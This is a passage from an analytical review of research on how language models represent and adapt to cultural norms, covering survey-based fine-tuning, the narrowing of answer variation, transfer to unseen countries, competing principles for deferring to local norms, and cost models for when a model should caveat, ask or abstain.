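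Both comparisons measure a model's competence, not its ability to recognize the limits of that competence. Training can improve the first while worsening the second. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy in the held-out countries from 40% to 50% and its average confidence there from 55% to 85%. Users in those countries would get fewer wrong answers, but the model's confidence would exceed its accuracy by 35 points instead of 15, so they would get less warning when an answer is wrong.

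### Ten countries in training, eight in the test

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran a clear test of this kind on values. They gave small open models a World Values Survey respondent's profile of 11 attributes, such as country, age, religion and income, and had them predict the person's answers to 16 questions. The training countries were Brazil, Canada, China, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

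The model was prompted to relate the profile to the question, weigh each option and then choose. It made eight attempts at a time, and each earned a reward if it matched the respondent's answer. The training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

The researchers then tested the models on Australia, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. Accuracy rose by 16.2 percentage points for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and by 5.3 for the largest (8 billion). The table gives fuller results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column measures how far the model's mix of answers is from people's, so lower is better.

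| Test | Accuracy before and after training | Mismatch with people's mix of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New people in the training countries | 36.2% → 49.0% | 0.194 → 0.151 |
| New countries | 36.9% → 48.4% | 0.197 → 0.183 |
| New questions | 34.3% → 36.3% | 0.215 → 0.210 |

About 90% of the gain in accuracy carried over to new countries, but only a third of the improvement in the mix of answers did. Very little carried over to new questions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that values depend largely on personal circumstances that have similar effects in different countries. This is plausible because religion, income or occupation predicted some answers better than country did.

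Another possible explanation is that the model mostly learned which answers are popular everywhere, since the questions in the new countries were the same 16 as in training. Knowing the popular answers can be enough to predict many people's responses. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested a rule that always gave the most common answer to each of six survey questions. It was right for 52.6% of respondents in 12 countries, about the same as GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues compared their models with other models, not with a rule like this, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

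They also trained only on "high-consensus" profiles, dropping any case in which people with the same profile answered a question differently. Only about a third of the samples shared a profile with another respondent, so the rest passed the filter automatically because there was no other answer to compare. The filter raised accuracy slightly, by 1.4 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but it also removed every example that could have taught the model that similar people disagree.

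In another test, Zhu and colleagues swapped high and low income in 5,446 profiles. On topics unrelated to money, such as religion and trust, the trained models changed their answers less often than the untrained ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models consider the whole person, but a model that had started giving nearly everyone the same answer would also change its answers less often.

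### Removing three countries from a mediation task

Transfer looked much worse in *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 1,661 dialogues, written by GPT-4o-mini, in which two people from different countries clash over a value. In one, a man from Cyprus and a woman from Singapore disagree about whether heavy drinkers make good neighbours. A model has to step in at the right moment and help the two understand each other. Another language model scores the intervention from 1 to 5.

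Lee and colleagues retrained three small models several times, withholding different data each time, and tested the models on the withheld data. The table shows how often two of the models intervened at the right moment, followed by their quality scores. The first two rows come from the ordinary test set.

| Training | Dialogues withheld for the test | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
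| None | – | 32.7%, 2.9 | 22.0%, 2.6 |
| Ordinary training set | – | 98.1%, 4.2 | 96.9%, 4.3 |
| Without one survey question on neighbours | 330 | 97.9%, 3.6 | 95.2%, 4.1 |
| Without the five most common scenario texts | 222 | 96.8%, 3.8 | 97.3%, 4.1 |
| Without China, Canada and Japan | 905 | 84.2%, 2.0 | 79.4%, 2.1 |

When the three countries were left out of training, quality fell below even the untrained models' scores, although those scores come from different dialogues. The third model, Phi-3.5-mini, was weaker throughout and also did worst on the withheld countries. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models depend on having seen the cultures involved.

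A simpler possible cause of the drop is that the model had less training data. Withholding the three countries removed 905 dialogues, more than half the total, and left 756 for training, compared with 1,331 and 1,439 in the other two experiments. Removing 905 dialogues at random would show how much of the drop comes from having less data. The scoring is another reason for doubt. It grades whether the intervention follows a prescribed technique, such as pointing to shared concerns when the speakers have split into "us" and "them". The technique is the same for every pair of countries, so it's not obvious why a model should need Japanese examples to apply it.

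The timing task is a little like flagging, since the model has to decide after every turn whether to speak up or stay silent. But the cue is a conflict between two other people in the text, so a model could be excellent at spotting it and never notice that its own advice doesn't fit the culture.

### A different survey instead of a different country

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, held out the survey rather than the country. They took answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, and had language models turn them into requests for advice. Each request came with one reply the person would like and one they would not. In one request, a Brazilian factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred reply tells her to report the problem through official channels.

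Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas from *LLM-GLOBE* and scored the answers on nine dimensions of culture, such as assertiveness and deference to power. The target scores came from GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%.

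Human evaluators in India and Japan also noticed the difference, picking the trained model's answer as more typical of their country a little over 70% of the time. Evaluators in Brazil picked it 58% of the time, which could be due to chance.

So what the models learned from one survey did carry over to another. But every copy had trained on its own target country, so this result doesn't directly test transfer to countries left out. The paper also reports figures that bear directly on that question. On the 1-to-7 scale, the five countries' real profiles differ from one another by 0.494 on average, but the five trained copies differ by only 0.089, or about 18% of the real variation.

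This lets us estimate how well a copy trained on another country would have done for India. Training on Indian data cut the error for India from 1.304 to 0.943. If the Indian copy differs from the others by about 0.089, the average for a pair of copies, then their error for India would be at most about 0.943 + 0.089 = 1.032. Training on another country would therefore have produced at least three quarters of the improvement.

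That is a kind of transfer, but it happens because the copies learned nearly the same thing. The training seems to have mostly moved Llama away from a default that suited none of the five countries. Even the Indian copy's remaining error was almost twice the average difference between any two of the countries.

### How accuracy can rise while answers narrow

Suppose 60% of people in a society give answer A to a question, 30% give B and 10% give C. A model that gives answers in the same proportions matches a randomly chosen person 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that always answers A matches 60% of the time. Training that rewards exact matches encourages the model to drop the minority answers, because doing so raises its accuracy.

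Ziaei measured this narrowing in 16 models by dividing the standard deviation of a model's answers by that of people's answers, for each country and question. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. The table shows one model, Llama 3.1 70B, at successive stages of training. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and the United States, and the others include Brazil, China, Kenya and Nigeria.

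| Latest stage of training | Accuracy | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The pretrained model's answers varied somewhat too much, by the same amount in Western and non-Western countries. Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions removed half of this variation, mostly in non-Western countries, and raised accuracy by less than one point. Fine-tuning on the World Values Survey then raised accuracy by eight points and reduced the variation further. In Nigeria the final ratio was 0.11. Nigeria was among the training countries, and Ziaei had held out only the questions, so including a country in the data doesn't prevent the model from understating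 how much its people's answers vary.

One of the held-out questions asks how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife. The final model and GPT-4o both answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, but the average Kenyan answer was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. A developer may well want a model to condemn wife-beating whatever the local average, but a model asked to predict people's views should be able to report that they disagree with that judgment.

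Some narrowing is unavoidable when a model gives one answer per person. If X is the description of a person and Y their answer, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term is the variation between people with different descriptions, and the second is the variation among people with the same description. A model that gives the average answer for each description can reproduce only the first. Ziaei estimates that a model that did this perfectly would keep about 31% of the spread. The final model kept less than that in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so there it also missed differences it could have predicted from the descriptions.

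Some obvious changes to the reward don't help. Ziaei rewarded a smaller Qwen model for each answer in proportion to how many people had given it. The model still gets the most reward by always giving the most popular answer, and its spread fell from 0.73 to 0.21. A plain reward for accuracy has the same flaw in theory, although it hardly changed the model in Ziaei's experiment. A reward that preserved disagreement would have to score the model's stated percentages for all the answers together and be highest when they match the real ones.

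### When different countries get the same answer

Training can also shrink the differences between a model's answers for different societies. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then had the models answer as people from different countries and measured how much the answers differed between countries, from 0 (identical) to 100. Real people's answers scored 37.9. The models' answers scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, even though each model's answers more closely matched those of the people it was imitating.

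A second version of the training left out the United States and Australia. The answers still collapsed, and the score for one Gemma model fell to 0.5, so American and Australian answers can't be the main cause of the collapse.

The models' shared answer was not always the most popular one among people. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of people said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models said "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models defaulted to a middle option that is never far from anyone's answer. But since more than half of people chose "somewhat", that option is closer to people's answers on average and would have been a better hedge.

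### What narrowing does to doubt

A narrowed model gives fewer signs of uncertainty. Asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree becomes almost useless. The final 70-billion-parameter model had come to put nearly all its probability on a single answer. When Ziaei sampled from its probabilities instead of taking its top choice, only 3.7% of its answers changed, although 42% of them were wrong.

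The loss of differences between countries matters more for warnings. Leading models would already give too few, because they underestimate how much everyday norms differ. If fine-tuning shrinks their estimates further, they will warn even fewer people, and the higher average accuracy will hide the problem.

Models may still contain information about how people's answers vary. When Ziaei asked GPT-4o to state what share of people would give each answer to the question about wife-beating, and then sampled from those shares, the variation in answers returned, but accuracy fell by 12 points. Ziaei did not try this on the fine-tuned models.

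A wider spread of answers doesn't necessarily mean a model is more uncertain, though. Ziaei also sent 5% of the questions to a weaker model that had not trained on the survey, which raised the ratio for Nigeria from 0.13 to 0.36 on a subset of the data. The combined system's errors became more varied, but it had no new information about Nigerians.

### Is CALM aware of its limits?

In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) present what they call a culturally self-aware language model, built on Qwen3-32B. It separates a text into its task, its explicit cultural content (such as idioms and honorifics) and subtler signals such as formality and indirectness. Training makes the model's representations of texts more similar when the texts come from the same culture and less similar when they come from different ones. Specialized parts of the network then combine the cultural signals into a list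 of numbers that the researchers call the model's cultural identity.

The self-awareness is in the next step. From this identity, CALM writes itself an instruction, which might begin "In a hierarchical society, it is customary to...", and drafts an answer. It then works backwards from the draft to the cultural identity the draft seems to express, and compares the two:

match = cos(identity before answering, identity inferred from the answer)

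If the match is below a threshold, CALM revises its identity and answers again.

This checks whether the model is consistent with itself. Suppose CALM wrongly represents Lao offices as places where juniors speak bluntly. It will generate an instruction to be blunt, write blunt advice, infer a blunt culture from that advice and find a perfect match. When the check does fail, CALM gives the user a second answer rather than a warning.

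The four main benchmarks score whether CALM is right, but none measures whether it can tell when it is wrong. One tests whether it can judge if statements about cultures are true, and another tests how well its internal representations distinguish values from different languages and cultures. The other two concern hate speech and stereotypes. The hate-speech test comes closest to measuring norms because it uses judgments from raters in five English-speaking countries. CALM matched those judgments 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for GPT-4.

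The check seems to improve competence, since CALM's score on cultural statements fell from 89.1 to 86.7 without it. It might also give a usable warning of wrong answers. Shen and colleagues could easily test this by recording the match for each first draft and calculating, separately for each society, how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Forecasting where training will fail

A held-out test can find a failure only after someone has trained the model and collected answers from the missing country. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) try to predict the side effects of training in advance, though they study transfer between values rather than between countries. For example, they cite earlier findings that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

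Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained four open Olmo and Qwen models on 49 of these values, one at a time, and measured how each training run changed the model's support for the other values in scenarios where two values conflict. To forecast these changes, they had each model, before this training, write replies that support a value and replies that oppose it. They then took the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of reply as that value's direction. The more similar two values' directions are, the more training on one should strengthen the other.

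The best forecasts of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the actual changes, while forecasts based on the similarity of the values' written descriptions reached only 0.05. So two values can have similar descriptions and still have little effect on each other in training. The same may be true of countries. If so, a survey-based measure such as cultural distance could predict transfer less well than the model's own representations.

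A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest. If forecasts and results both follow bell curves, a developer who picked the fifth of cases with the worst forecasts would find about 42% of the cases whose results are actually in the worst fifth, compared with 20% by guessing. That might be good enough to decide where to collect data first, but not to decide which countries are safe to leave untested.

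The method is also harder to apply to countries than to values. An untrained model can write a reply that supports honesty because it has a concept of honesty. To find a direction for Lao workplace norms, it would have to write replies that Lao employees would approve of, and if its information about Laos is wrong, the forecast will be based on the same mistake. People in Laos would have to supply or check the examples. A few dozen might be enough for a forecast, though nobody seems to have tried. The developer would then know something about where the model is likely to fail, but the model would be no better at warning the employee in Vientiane.

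## When trained values and local norms conflict, which is wrong?

Most tests of cultural knowledge count a model as wrong when its answer differs from the answers people in a society give. That standard is fair for the employee in Bangkok but bad for some survey questions. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of New Zealanders told the World Values Survey that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. A model that tells a user in Tajikistan that it is never justified departs from the local norm, but few people would want a developer to change its answer.

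### Two claims a flag can make

A flag can mean that people here judge something differently, which is a descriptive claim. It can also mean that the model should therefore judge it differently too, which is a normative claim. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that statements about what is the case do not, on their own, imply what anyone ought to do. For example, the fact that most people in an office think it is wrong to correct a manager in public does not imply, without a further premise, that the model should advise waiting.

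The employee in Bangkok wants the mistake fixed and wants to stay on good terms with the manager. If a public correction would humiliate the manager, waiting serves both aims. The model can recommend waiting based on those aims without holding that juniors should defer to seniors, just as someone can tell a tourist to drive on the left without thinking the left is better.

Suppose a husband asks whether it is reasonable to expect to know where his wife is at all times, and most people around him would say yes. His own aims can't settle the question, because the burden falls on his wife. The model needs a principle for when local opinion should decide.

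The descriptive claim can be true and useful even if the model rejects the normative one. A woman who asks whether she may refuse a marriage her parents have arranged needs to know how her family and neighbours are likely to react, even if the model is certain that she may refuse.

### Let the local majority decide

One answer is that the model should always follow the majority where the user lives. This is plainly right for many norms, because local opinion creates them. For example, whether an open correction is an insult depends on what people there take it to mean, so the majority can't be wrong about it. Another reason to follow the majority is that nobody in Thailand chose an American company to decide how Thais should treat their managers.

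This principle makes every dissenter wrong by definition. A woman in Tajikistan who says that husbands should never hit their wives would be mistaken until half the country agreed with her. People who change a norm nearly always start in the minority, so a model that followed this principle would side against them.

It is also unclear which majority counts, because the majority view in the employee's office, city and country may differ. People express different values in different settings, so Bravansky and colleagues propose asking them which values matter to them in a particular use of AI, such as therapy or education.

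### Keep a core and adapt the rest

A second answer is that a short list of principles, such as human rights, holds everywhere, and local norms decide the rest. This gives sensible results in both cases above. Local norms decide when the employee should speak up, since nobody's rights are at stake, but human rights limit what the husband may demand, because his demands affect his wife's freedom. The principles also have some claim to be shared across cultures, since African, Arab and Southeast Asian states have adopted human rights charters of their own.

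Zhou and colleagues tested whether models with less Western values conflict with such a list more often. They put World Values Survey questions to five models, all now old, and compared the answers with those of people in different countries. Three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters, and the majority verdict counted. The first column of figures is a rank correlation that shows how much more a model's answers resembled those of people in Western countries than those of people elsewhere. The other columns give the share of answers that violated each charter.

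| Model | Western lean | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that answers from the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than GPT-4's to violate human rights, and conclude that representing more cultures risks repeating discriminatory beliefs. But GPT-3.5 leaned further West than GPT-4, and its answers violated the Universal Declaration about as often as Qwen's and all three regional charters more often than BLOOM's. GPT-4 may have had fewer violations simply because it was the best model of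 the five. The gaps are also small. The published percentages suggest that each model gave about 350 answers, so BLOOM and GPT-4 differ by about 13 answers on the Universal Declaration. When Zhou and colleagues checked 150 verdicts by hand, 9% were wrong.

The judges also sometimes mistook description for approval. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often" when asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. The judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government, although the answer reports an abuse without endorsing it. Training a model to avoid such answers would teach it to deny that abuses happen.

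The case is clearer from single questions than from the totals. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time. In the examples Zhou and colleagues list, people in less Western, poorer or less democratic countries were more likely to give the offending answer. A developer who trained a model to match every country's majority would therefore sometimes train it to endorse statements like these, regardless of the correlation across five old models.

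The weak point of this position is that someone has to choose and interpret the core, probably the same developers and raters whose judgment is in doubt. The American Anthropological Association raised this worry in 1947, when it warned that a declaration of human rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the declaration a year later. The regional charters share its main principles, but the African charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the Arab and Southeast Asian ones give more to state sovereignty.

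Interpretation is difficult even with an agreed text. The two researchers who checked the verdicts by hand disagreed on 12% of the answers, for instance on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights. The three models got most of these disputed cases wrong but made few mistakes where the researchers agreed.

### Report the range of views and let the user decide

On the third view, a model should describe how people in the society judge a behaviour and how divided they are, then leave the decision to the user. The user knows the manager and the office, and may have good reasons to ignore the norm, as people who know a norm well often do.

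The best evidence for this comes from PACT, a benchmark in *Whose Norms?* made up of scenarios where a norm clashes with a personal preference. In one scenario, a guest in Ukraine would rather leave some food on the plate, but the host expects guests to finish. In the human study, 200 participants in five countries made 4,098 judgments about 63 scenarios set in their own and other countries. They said what they would do themselves and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The table shows how often the participants and six models chose the personal preference over the norm.

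| Who answered | "What would you do?" | "What is appropriate?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants in Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| Participants in India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| Participants in South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| Participants in the United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| Participants in the United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |
| Six models, on average | 32.6% | 15.3% |

Brazilians were more willing to follow their own preferences than they thought others would approve of, while South Africans were stricter with themselves than they thought society required. So even an accurate account of a norm doesn't show what a person there would do, let alone what they should do.

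The paper suggests that participants agreed least about their own countries because people see more variety in their own group and have simpler ideas of unfamiliar cultures. Norms may look firmer to outsiders than to the people who live with them. If so, a model that learned Thai manners from guidebooks for foreigners will describe them as more rigid than they are.

The models made norms look more rigid than people did. Averaged over the five countries, people judged the personal preference appropriate 28% of the time, even though they were told the other option was the local expectation. The models did so about half as often. Five of the six models (GPT-5.4-mini and small versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek) were stricter than people, and only OLMo-2 was more lenient. A descriptive flag from one of the stricter models would tend to overstate how much a user has to conform.

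A larger test with the same models gives another reason to leave the decision to the user. When the models had to choose between norm and preference, they allowed the preference more often in Western and Latin American settings than in much of Asia and the Middle East. Llama allowed it most often for Australia and least often for Bangladesh. The scenarios differ between countries, so some of the norms may be more binding. But people's reasons also made little difference to the models' choices. The models allowed preferences based on health, privacy or bodily comfort 23.5% of the time, and trivial ones, such as using whichever hand is free, 24.4% of the time.

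The models are also poor at the task this position would give them, which is to report the range of views accurately. That requires identifying which norms people dispute, and even the best model's correlation with human disagreement was only .24.

Better models might fix that, but leaving the judgment to the user would still be fair only when the user bears the consequences. If a husband wants to know where his wife is and the model replies only that 60% of his neighbours would agree with him, the reply is true, but it probably encourages him, and his wife bears the consequences.

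### What the developers say

OpenAI takes the middle position, at least on paper. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, calls human rights "paramount" and ranks instructions by authority. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model may set them aside because of context alone, including what it knows about the user. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, adapting to a country must never override anything ranked above guidelines, except to comply with the law. OpenAI encourages but does not require companies that build on its models to observe the same limit.

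OpenAI says more about countries in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which describes a trial version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The company wants AI to reflect local norms and values, but says localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. Advice to wait until after the meeting is neither a matter of tone nor a fact, so this rule doesn't settle the Bangkok case. OpenAI also promises that when a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer will state what kind of information is missing and why. The document contains no matching promise for local norms. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* in August 2026. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* include a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but nothing on localization.

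Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines good values as genuine care and practical wisdom, and explicitly not as a fixed set of correct values. Its seven absolute prohibitions cover matters such as weapons of mass destruction and would not decide any of the cases above. Under the constitution, users and the companies deploying Claude can supply context that changes which action is best, but can't change the standards for judging it. If a user's location counts as context, the same care for the employee could lead to different advice in Utrecht and Bangkok, while the husband's location would affect the advice much less.

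Askell and colleagues also accept answers given within a framework when the context makes that clear. Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, and it could presumably explain what Thai coworkers expect without endorsing it. Askell and colleagues also worry that a model talking to so many people could make everyone's views more alike, which is an argument for reporting the range of views. But they consider it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, so Claude could not always limit itself to reporting what others think.

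Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights into a constitution of this kind as a partial remedy. However, Anthropic has moved away from its previous constitution, which was a list of standalone principles, and argues in *Claude’s new constitution* that models need to understand the reasons behind such principles. Both companies concede that their models do not always behave as these documents intend.

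### What should a detector look for?

The three positions disagree about which mismatches are errors, as these invented cases show.

| What the model does | Majority decides | Core plus local norms | Report the range of views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the employee in Bangkok to correct the manager now, when most people there would object | Error | Error | Error if it doesn't mention the objection |
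| Tells a user in Dushanbe that a husband must never hit his wife | Error | Correct | Error if it hides or misstates local opinion |
| Reports a 60–40 majority as if everyone agreed | Harmless, since the majority is right | Usually harmless | Error |
| Advises a user in Tokyo on the basis of an outdated picture of Japanese offices | Error | Error | Error |

All three positions count the last case as an error, because each requires an accurate account of local opinion. Under the first, the model acts on that account directly. Under the second, it uses the account to adapt everything outside the core, and under the third, it gives the account as its answer. A detector should therefore look for errors in the model's account of local opinion, which developers can check against residents' ratings. Training the detector on judgments of whether the model should have deferred would build in one of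 the three positions. Those judgments would also be least reliable in the disputed cases, as the human rights judgments were.

Descriptive mismatches come in two kinds, and a detector needs to tell them apart. Let d be the rating a model gives a behaviour by default, e its estimate of the average rating in the user's society, and m the real average. Then

gap = |d − m|

error = |e − m|

On the everyday-norms survey's scale from −2.5 to +2.5, suppose the model rates correcting a manager in public at +1.2 by default, and people in the user's society rate it at −0.8, a gap of 2. If the model estimates the local rating at −0.8, its error is zero, and it can confidently report that people there disagree with its default. If it estimates +0.6, its error is 1.4, and it will report that views there are only slightly stricter. A detector trained only on errors would not flag the first case, where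 a flag is needed and easy to get right. A detector trained only on gaps would flag both cases but couldn't show that the second estimate is wrong. A detector would also have to compare the spread of people's ratings with the spread the model reports to catch the false unanimity in the third row of the table.

The detector should flag a gap between the model's values and local norms in Dushanbe as well as in Bangkok, even if the developer is sure that the model's view of wife-beating is right. A woman in Dushanbe who is thinking of leaving a violent husband needs to know how many people around her would take his side. The developer's position matters only after detection, when a published rule has to determine how far the gap should change the advice.

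## What should a model do when it suspects a mismatch?

A model that suspects its advice may not suit the user's society can answer with a caveat, ask where the user is, describe the norms of several societies, look up the local norm, or abstain. These options overlap. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) say that abstention includes cautious answers with a disclaimer and answers that present several perspectives. They also argue that after abstaining, a model should seek more information from the user or other sources.

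The best choice depends on why the model is unsure.

| Response | Uncertainty it addresses | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer with a caveat | Slight model ignorance, on a point the user can check | The user ignores the caveat |
| Ask where the user is | A missing society, if the model knows the norms of the likely ones | The model doesn't know the norm there either |
| Give several societies' norms | A missing society, if only a few are likely | The list leaves out the user's society |
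| Look the norm up | Model ignorance, if a local source describes the norm | Nobody has written the norm down |
| Abstain | Model ignorance that the model can't remove | The user has nobody else to ask |

None of these responses removes disagreement between people, but a model can report that disagreement, and the employee can consider it alongside what they know about their own manager.

Some questions stay open even when the facts are clear. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of whether a company should put profit or its employees' well-being first. Any single answer depends on how much weight each gets, which the question doesn't specify. A model can avoid choosing the weights itself by refusing or by asking about the user's priorities, but this leaves the user without a decision.

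### When is it worth asking or abstaining?

The choice also depends on what each response costs the user. Let W be the cost of wrong advice, A the cost of an abstention, which leaves the user to find out elsewhere, and Q the cost of having to answer a question. Right advice costs nothing. If the model's best advice is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p)W on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when (1 − p)W < A, which gives the threshold

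p > 1 − A / W

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces such rules to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections.

Asking adds the cost Q, but the model can then choose between answering and abstaining with the society known. If p(c) is the chance that the user is in society c, and p_c is the chance that the model's best advice for that society is right,

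cost of asking = Q + Σ_c p(c) · min[(1 − p_c)W, A]

The model should choose the option with the least downside. For example, an employee may ask about correcting a manager but not name a country.

| Possible country | Chance | Best advice | Chance that it is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | 60% | Speak up now | 90% |
| Thailand | 30% | Wait | 80% |
| Laos | 10% | Wait | 55% |

"Right" here means acceptable to people in the office, leaving aside whether a model should defer to them. Suppose the penalty is 10 for wrong advice, 3 for abstaining and 1 for asking a question. If the model doesn't ask, its best advice is to speak up, which is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 64.5%. Advice is better than abstaining only if its chance of being right is above 1 − 3/10, or 70%, so the model should abstain rather than answer (an expected penalty of 3 rather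 than 3.55). Asking lowers the expected penalty to 1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.5, so the model should ask. It should then advise Dutch and Thai employees and abstain if the employee works in Laos.

If the loss from wrong advice were only 4, the model should answer immediately instead of asking, because the expected loss would be 1.42 for answering and 1.66 for asking.

If an employee has already named Laos, the model's remaining option is to look the norm up. Suppose the delay from a search counts as a loss of 0.5. If the search raises the chance of good advice from 55% to 80%, the total expected loss is 2.5, which is lower than the loss from abstaining. If it raises the chance only to 60%, the model should still abstain, and the search will only have added delay. Gains that small are realistic, judging by how little web search helped models with cultural facts.

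The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model assigns a 95% probability to its advice for Laos being right, it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from answering, when the true expected loss is 4.5. It will then answer when it should abstain.

### Guess, list or ask?

A model may not need to ask, because users often give clues to where they live. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested this with 4,992 conversations set in ten countries. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer at Fnac.com, a French shop. The models (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and several Qwen, Llama and Gemma models) had to name the user's country. In a separate test, they had to read a value, such as a temperature, from a picture and give it in units that would suit the user.

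With one clue, the best model of each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two it was almost always right. The models' choice of units improved much more slowly as clues were added. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, this gap largely closed in the bigger models. Units are easier than norms because each country has a standard. But the result suggests that a developer should have a model infer the country as a separate step rather than rely on it to use the clues unprompted.

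When given no clues about the user's country, the models mostly answered "unknown", which is correct. But the larger Qwen model named the United States 94% of the time, and a model that guesses the country this way has no reason to ask the user about it.

Language alone is a weak clue to a user's culture. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, found that the language of a question changes the cultural context a model draws on. But people speak Spanish in many countries, and a Thai employee may write in English. Guessing a user's culture also risks stereotyping them, for example if they belong to two cultures. In *NORMCRAFT* (2026), one model writes short statements about the relevant norms for another to use, and is told not to infer anyone's culture from names or language.

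Models often list several countries' answers instead of asking which country the user means. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models 44 factual questions, such as what number to call for emergency services, in 12 languages without naming a country. When a user asked in Korean for their international dialling code, one model replied that it depended on the location and gave the codes for South Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan.

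The American answer appeared in 50% of responses in languages other than English, although it matched the local answer only 26% of the time. Mor-Lan and colleagues interpret the difference as a bias towards the United States, and found that it grew when instruction training led models to list more answers. Longer lists explain part of the increase because they are more likely to include any given country. The 6.5% of responses that gave the American answer instead of the local one are clearer evidence of bias. Lists also tended to favour populous countries, so a user in Honduras or Mali was less likely to find their own answer. A list of norms would probably also make countries look too similar to show that the choice of country matters, because the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested underestimated how much societies differ.

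Asking avoids these problems, but models do it too rarely. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, reports that models are far less likely than people to ask follow-up questions. It also reports that two recent benchmarks show the same tendency. Training can help, for instance by rewarding a question according to how much it improves the rest of the conversation.

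Two existing designs would suit tests of missing cultural context, which these benchmarks do not focus on. *MAPLE* (2026) pairs each question that names no country with two countries where the right answers differ, then checks whether a model changes its answer when told the country. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores a model's whole policy for when to ask, not just the quality of individual questions. An evaluator could combine them by testing a model on norms that differ between two countries and norms that are the same in both. A model with a good policy would ask about the country only when the norms differ. In the employee's case, asking makes sense if Dutch and Thai managers react differently to being corrected. It would not make sense for a question about whether to play phone games during a job interview.

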